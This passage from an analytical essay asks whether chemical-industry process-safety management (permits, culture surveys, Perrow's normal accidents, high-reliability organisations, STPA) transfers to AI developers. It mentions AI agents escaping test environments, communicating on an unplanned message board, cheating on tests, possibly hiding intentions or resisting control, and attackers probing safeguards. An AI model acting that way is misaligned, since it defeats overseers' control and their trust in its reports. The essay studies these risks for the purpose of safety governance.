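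Process companies were slow to adopt these methods. *The impact of the BP baker report* (Rodriguez et al., 2011) describes responses from 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list, questioned two years after the Baker panel reported. Most knew the report, thought it important and believed its findings applied beyond BP. But according to the paper's summary, few organisations had used the panel's freely available survey. If companies in the industry where the accident happened were this slow, an AI developer is unlikely to adopt the method just because it exists.

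No AI developer appears to have published a comparable assessment. The EU Code of Practice comes closest to calling for one. It says signatories should promote a healthy risk culture, and one of the signs it lists is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns, but it does not require companies to publish the results. Anthropic has already surveyed its staff about how they use its models, so the practical obstacles to a safety culture survey are small. METR's embedded evaluators could ask the questions and compare the answers with what they see.

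## Whether the process-safety model carries over to AI

An AI developer has good reason to copy a permit system or a culture survey only if such practices work on plants and would work for the same reasons at the developer. The argument for copying them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Severe AI accidents, like plant accidents, are rare, costly and partly organisational in cause.
2. Process safety management reduces such accidents.
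3. Whatever makes it work already exists at AI developers or can be created there.
4. So AI developers should adopt it.

### Are AI accidents like plant accidents?

The claim about organisational causes has the most support. *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) reports that European officials reviewed the major accidents reported under the first Seveso directive and found that management failures had contributed to more than 85% of them. The Hugging Face breach fits this pattern, because OpenAI staff had seen the agents' message board weeks earlier but the people in charge did not know about it.

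The 85% figure is less informative than it looks, because investigators who look for a management failure after an explosion will usually find one, and because the figure excludes plants that had no accident. If most of those plants had similar failures, the failures would do little to explain why some plants explode.

Rarity is harder to judge. Minor AI incidents are already common, but no known accident at an AI developer has killed people on the scale of Flixborough, so nobody knows whether such an accident would resemble the incidents of 2026. The harm it caused might also have no clear limit. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, points out that even a catastrophic bridge collapse will not kill a billion people, whereas leading AI developers discuss human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit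 that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay as its authors' own views. The first premise is reasonable for the incidents seen so far, but a guess for the worst possible accidents.

### Does process safety management reduce accidents?

The available data do not show the large effect that American regulators expected. OSHA projected that six to ten years after its 1992 rule, the risk would be 80% lower and the rule would be preventing 264 deaths and 1,534 injuries and illnesses a year. Rosenthal's co-author Michael Elliott found no statistically significant trend in reported accidents or injuries at American sites between 1995 and 1999. In Europe, the number of major accidents stayed roughly constant, and a 2004 review found no change in their average severity.

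A longer study found a modest improvement. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has its own accident-prevention rule, the Risk Management Program, which dates from 1996 and requires sites to report their accidents. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) followed 10,446 sites that reported in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005, with each report covering the previous five years. Accident rates fell significantly, mainly because fewer employees and contractors were hurt. Accidents did not become less severe, and those with consequences outside the site did not become less common. The researchers thought that changes in how sites reported injuries might explain some or all of the improvement. But the same sites held more hazardous material in the second period, so a constant accident rate could hide some progress.

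These studies could easily have missed a real benefit. The American data begin after OSHA's rule took effect, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Major accidents are also too rare to reveal a moderate change. An industry might have 20 in one five-year period and 10 in the next. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. An 80% reduction, from 20 to 4, would be much harder to miss. The evidence therefore counts against OSHA's projection more than against a modest benefit.

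Reportable accidents fell 45%, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*. The EPA cites this drop as evidence that its older requirements were effective enough. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposes to remove or weaken many requirements added in 2024, partly on the grounds that no specific data show that they reduce releases. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) objects that the figures predate the main provisions of the 2024 rule, and that 335 accidents in the same period had effects beyond the site.

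The decline suggests that something improved, but new technology or a change in the number of sites could have caused it. It also cannot show that the 2024 requirements are unnecessary, because they had not yet taken effect. Few measures against rare accidents could individually meet the EPA's standard of proof, and an AI developer that adopted this standard could justify dropping almost any safeguard.

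Comparing countries is no easier. *Process Safety Regulation*, a paper presented through AIChE, examines an insurer's claim, repeated by the US Chemical Safety Board, that American refineries lost three times as much money to incidents as a group of European ones. The claim is about financial losses rather than accident rates, and refineries on the two continents may differ in age, size and insurance cover as well as in regulation, so it is limited evidence for favouring European safety cases over OSHA's rule.

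Rosenthal and colleagues consider two explanations for the disappointing results. Either management systems matter less than experts believe, or the rules failed to make companies run effective ones. They favour the second and suspect that many firms, perhaps most, have no effective system. This is plausible, given what the Baker panel found at BP, but the argument becomes circular if an accident is taken as proof that a system was ineffective. The researchers saw the need to define effectiveness in advance, and proposed comparing sites that had accidents with similar sites that did not, to see which survey answers distinguished them.

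That method needs thousands of sites, and there are only about a dozen leading AI developers. Developers could instead compare teams or agent runs, using escapes from test environments as the outcome. They would have to start counting before they introduced a new practice, which the American regulators did not do.

The number of sites covered by the EPA's rule fell from 15,145 to 12,065 between the two rounds of reports, largely because companies reduced or diluted their chemical stocks to below the thresholds. Many switched to safer materials, such as alternatives to chlorine gas for treating water. Kleindorfer and colleagues warn that some sites may have failed to report. Still, a threshold can encourage a company to remove a hazard, at least when the company can make the same product without it. An AI developer has less reason to stay below a capability threshold, because the capability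 is often what it sells.

The second premise is therefore plausible but unproven. It is clear how individual practices could prevent accidents. For example, a valve that passes its proof test is more likely to close when needed. But nobody has shown that the whole system prevents a large share of major accidents.

### Learning without a disaster

Process safety rules have usually followed deaths. Flixborough and Seveso led to the first European directive, the 1984 gas release in Bhopal, India, led to an American law on emergency planning, and an explosion that killed 23 people in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989 helped bring about the OSHA and EPA rules. If the first severe AI accident were irreversible, as Robinson fears, AI developers could not learn this way. Collman and his co-authors observe that people drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt was introduced.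 Society could survive that delay because no car crash could end civilisation.

The best reply is that developers can start with what other industries have already learned from accidents. Piper Alpha, for example, showed that the night shift must know what equipment the day shift has dismantled. Developers can also use hazard studies to identify possible accidents before they happen, and they can learn from their own near misses, which are plentiful.

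Near misses teach people about a catastrophe only if the two have similar causes. Process engineers learned at Texas City that fewer minor injuries did not mean a lower risk of explosion. An AI developer could likewise become good at stopping agents that cheat on tests without learning much about a model that hides its intentions for months. Learning from near misses therefore works for failures of containment and communication, but much less well for kinds of behaviour that no model has yet shown.

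### A hazard that nobody fully understands

Chemists can usually measure how much heat a reaction gives off, but AI developers cannot derive a model's behaviour from its design. Collman and colleagues argue that the developers' frameworks hide the resulting uncertainty. They examined the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had in force in early 2025, and xAI's first draft of a framework for its future models. The companies have since replaced or revised these documents.

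Critics of AI developers' safety frameworks compare AI development with walking through a minefield. The walker has to avoid the mines already detected, get better at detecting mines, and avoid those nobody can detect yet. In their view, the frameworks attempt the first task and sometimes the second but almost entirely neglect the third. Meta, for example, considered a catastrophe only if the company could identify a causal path to it and simulate a scenario along that path. Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough, yet its policy called for a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk.

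The critics also object that the frameworks treat tests as more conclusive than they are. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model that fails the test may still have it. Abilities also tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a threshold on the developer's list may have crossed another that nobody thought to list.

Collman and his co-authors base their model of better practice partly on the petroleum industry. An oil company may count a risk as known only once it has formally documented it, with either a plan to reduce it or a manager's signature accepting it. Under this definition, the message board was still an unknown risk at OpenAI in June, although a team had seen it in May. They want developers to go further and estimate their total risk, including risk from dangers they have not anticipated. Even a rough guess would be useful, because a 20% chance of disaster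 calls for a different decision than a 0.2% chance.

A developer could object that such a number would be invented, and process safety partly supports this objection. The reviews after Buncefield found precise calculations based on error rates whose source nobody could trace. Nancy Leveson, the originator of STPA, also doubts that probabilities are always the best way to understand risk. Dobbe adds that a single probability can combine many dangerous situations without showing how to prevent any of them. But a company that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to train the next model. Publishing a guess would at least let outsiders see what the company was assuming. The company could also check part of the guess by recording how many of its serious incidents fell outside the risks it had listed.

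Engineers can protect people from a system they don't fully understand, provided they leave wide margins. Before they could calculate loads accurately, they built pressure vessels with thicker walls. For a poorly understood model, the equivalent is to isolate it strongly, give it few permissions and be ready to stop early. But some of those older structures still failed in ways their designers had not imagined, as the MIRI essay points out.

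Parts of the critique are now out of date. Google DeepMind's framework now covers harmful manipulation, and developers have done more to monitor the models they use internally. But SaferAI's later study found that almost no company had promised to look for risks it had not already listed, so the central complaint remained valid through at least 2025.

### Models change faster than rules

Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* recounts thirty years of changes to the EPA's accident-prevention rule. The agency adopted the rule in 1996 and added requirements in 2017. It withdrew many of them in 2019, before companies had to comply with the main ones, and restored many in 2024. In 2026 it proposed to remove many of them again, before the May 2027 deadline for complying with most of the 2024 additions. AI developers release several generations of models in the time it takes to settle one such requirement.

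Technical standards also develop slowly. Ziosi and colleagues note that most existing standards for AI risk were written for narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and that rapid change has prevented a stable scientific consensus on newer systems. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, notes that safety norms for new technologies have often taken many decades to mature.

Process safety separates procedures that last from technical details that change. OSHA's 1992 rule on management of change still applies to equipment invented since then, because it requires a review without prescribing the result. Similarly, a requirement to name the person who may restart work will make as much sense for next year's AI model as for this year's, while a list of approved jailbreak tests might be useless by then.

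Reviewers still face time pressure. If a review takes longer than the developer is willing to wait, the developer must make fewer changes, accept weaker reviews or automate part of the work. A rule that leaves this choice to the product team will probably produce weaker reviews.

### An opponent who looks for the gap

A criminal who wants help from an AI model will look for the weakest safeguard, whereas corrosion does not target the thinnest point of a pipe. In the MIRI essay's example, a defender who covers 99% of the possible attacks can still succeed only 1% of the time. The same coverage would probably stop a hazard that strikes at random, but an attacker can keep trying until something works. This suggests that AI developers should borrow from computer security, where engineers assume that somebody will search for gaps.

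Security also limits what a company can safely publish. The EPA's rule was meant to tell people about chemical hazards near their homes, but the agency restricted the circulation of worst-case scenarios because attackers could use them. AI developers face a similar conflict over whether to publish detailed reports of how their filters fail. Process safety usually favours openness with neighbours, but that preference is not enough to resolve the conflict.

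But misuse is only one source of harm, and a safeguard with 99% coverage is more useful against an attacker with limited time than against one who can try everything. Many of the failures of 2026 had little to do with outside attackers. For example, staff did not pass on a warning, a test environment was misconfigured, and nobody had a complete list of the running copies of a model. Process safety helps more with such problems than cryptography does. Developers could sensibly use security methods for theft and misuse, process-safety methods for their own operations, and both for agents that might resist control.

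### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow would doubt that any of these methods could make a sufficiently complicated AI system safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after Three Mile Island, he classified systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can usually postpone a muddled decision, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

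Nuclear and chemical plants are complex and tightly coupled. Small faults can combine in an unexpected way and spread before anyone understands them, so Perrow considered occasional accidents normal for such systems, however good the management. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact. He also saw a conflict in how to run these plants, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires them to follow central orders exactly.

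OpenAI's test environment had both properties in July 2026. The agents interacted through a message board that nobody had planned, and their commands took effect faster than staff could read them. But coupling is easier to loosen in software than in a reactor. A developer can pause agents, divide them among separate networks and run fewer at once. These changes slow the work, which makes them less attractive under competitive pressure.

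Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, answered Perrow by studying organisations that ran hazardous systems and had very few serious accidents. These high-reliability organisations included American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews normally follow strict routines, but in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. This addresses the conflict Perrow described between central orders and local judgement.

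The researchers chose organisations that had succeeded, so their studies cannot show how many others had the same habits and still suffered a disaster. An aircraft carrier's crew also repeats the same operation thousands of times and sees at once whether it went well. AI developers lack that repetition because their models keep changing, and a model's bad behaviour may stay hidden.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses, although the absence of accidental nuclear war had seemed to support the high-reliability school. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which sent pilots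 to their nuclear-armed interceptors, and an officer had to stop the aircraft from taking off. The alarm was a safeguard, so the incident illustrates Perrow's point about added parts. Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better.

The two schools are easier to reconcile than their debate suggests. Good management can make accidents much rarer without eliminating them, and whether that is enough depends on how much harm the worst accident could do. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons but to keep and improve chemical plants, because he thought the possible harm from chemical plants was tolerable. Anyone who applies his reasoning to AI must first decide whether its possible harm is closer to that of chemical plants or to that of nuclear power and weapons.

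### When every part works

Leveson has criticised both schools for equating reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but a system of reliable parts can still be dangerous. Her followers believe that accidents in software-based systems come more from unsafe interactions than from broken parts, so checking a list of elements or counting layers can miss the cause.

*Process Safety, Gorillas and AI*, a post on a process safety blog, gives the example of a refinery where engineers tell an AI controller to maximise output without exceeding the equipment's limits. The controller gets 1–2% more output by running continuously very close to those limits. It breaks no rule and has no fault, but a sticking valve or a drifting instrument could now push the unit out of control. Conversely, an agent that fails at half its tasks may be quite safe if it has no access to anything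 important.

Dobbe applies Leveson's argument to software that predicts crime. Designers may adjust the model until it passes a statistical fairness test, yet police may still use its predictions to make more arrests in districts they already patrol heavily. If those arrests become training data, the next version will learn the same bias. Testing the model alone would not reveal this, because the harm comes from how the model, the officers and the data affect one another.

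In his 2025 paper, Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He regards safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations that use the model, so improving the model alone can never be enough. This is a serious problem for developers that sell one model for thousands of uses they don't control, but less serious for agents that a developer uses internally, because the developer can describe the entire system and change any part of it.

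The critique applies to the six elements if a company treats them as separate departments. A review that examined training, equipment and procedures one at a time could have missed the gap between the OpenAI staff who repaired the service on July 5 and those who knew about the message board. But process safety already includes some ways to examine interactions, such as management of change, and ordinary failures such as stuck valves still matter. The system-safety school also has no better accident statistics than the approach it criticises. Its case rests on analyses of past accidents and on trials in which methods such as STPA found additional hazards.

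### Which elements survive

The objections affect the six elements differently.

| Objection | Elements that survive largely intact | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| There may be no second try | Engineering and design; systems and procedures; human factors; culture | Knowledge and assurance must rely on near misses and analysis, because a record without disasters proves little |
| Nobody fully understands the models | Systems and procedures; human factors; culture | Engineering needs wide margins and controls outside the model; competence includes knowing what tests cannot show; assurance must allow for missed abilities |
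| Models change faster than rules | Systems and procedures; human factors; culture | Competence standards and test results need early expiry dates; safeguards need fresh checks after each change |
| Misuse involves an opponent | Knowledge and competence; systems and procedures; culture | Engineering and assurance must plan for the best attack instead of the average fault; human factors must include deception |
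| Complex, tightly coupled systems will have accidents | Engineering and design, where it simplifies the system or adds slack | The other five can make accidents rarer but cannot rule them out |
| Accidents come from unsafe interactions | All six, as separate tasks | Somebody must analyse how the elements affect one another |

Assurance carries over to AI least well, which is a problem because a developer depends on it to learn whether the other five elements work. Procedures and culture carry over better because they concern how people pass on warnings and stop work, and those problems are much the same whether the hazard is a chemical or software.

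The third premise is therefore partly true, and the conclusion should be narrower. Many of the practices cost little compared with training a large model, so a developer can reasonably adopt them without proof that they prevent major accidents. For example, naming who may restart a dangerous evaluation takes almost no effort. More burdensome measures, such as delaying every model by months, need a stronger argument based on the size of the harm they might prevent.

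Adopting these practices also doesn't show that a developer should go ahead with its next model. Collman and his co-authors do not expect today's companies to find adequate safeguards against a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than people and pursues its own aims. If they are right, a developer with excellent permits, audits and drills should still stop. Under process safety, too, a company that cannot make a proposed plant acceptably safe is not supposed to build it.
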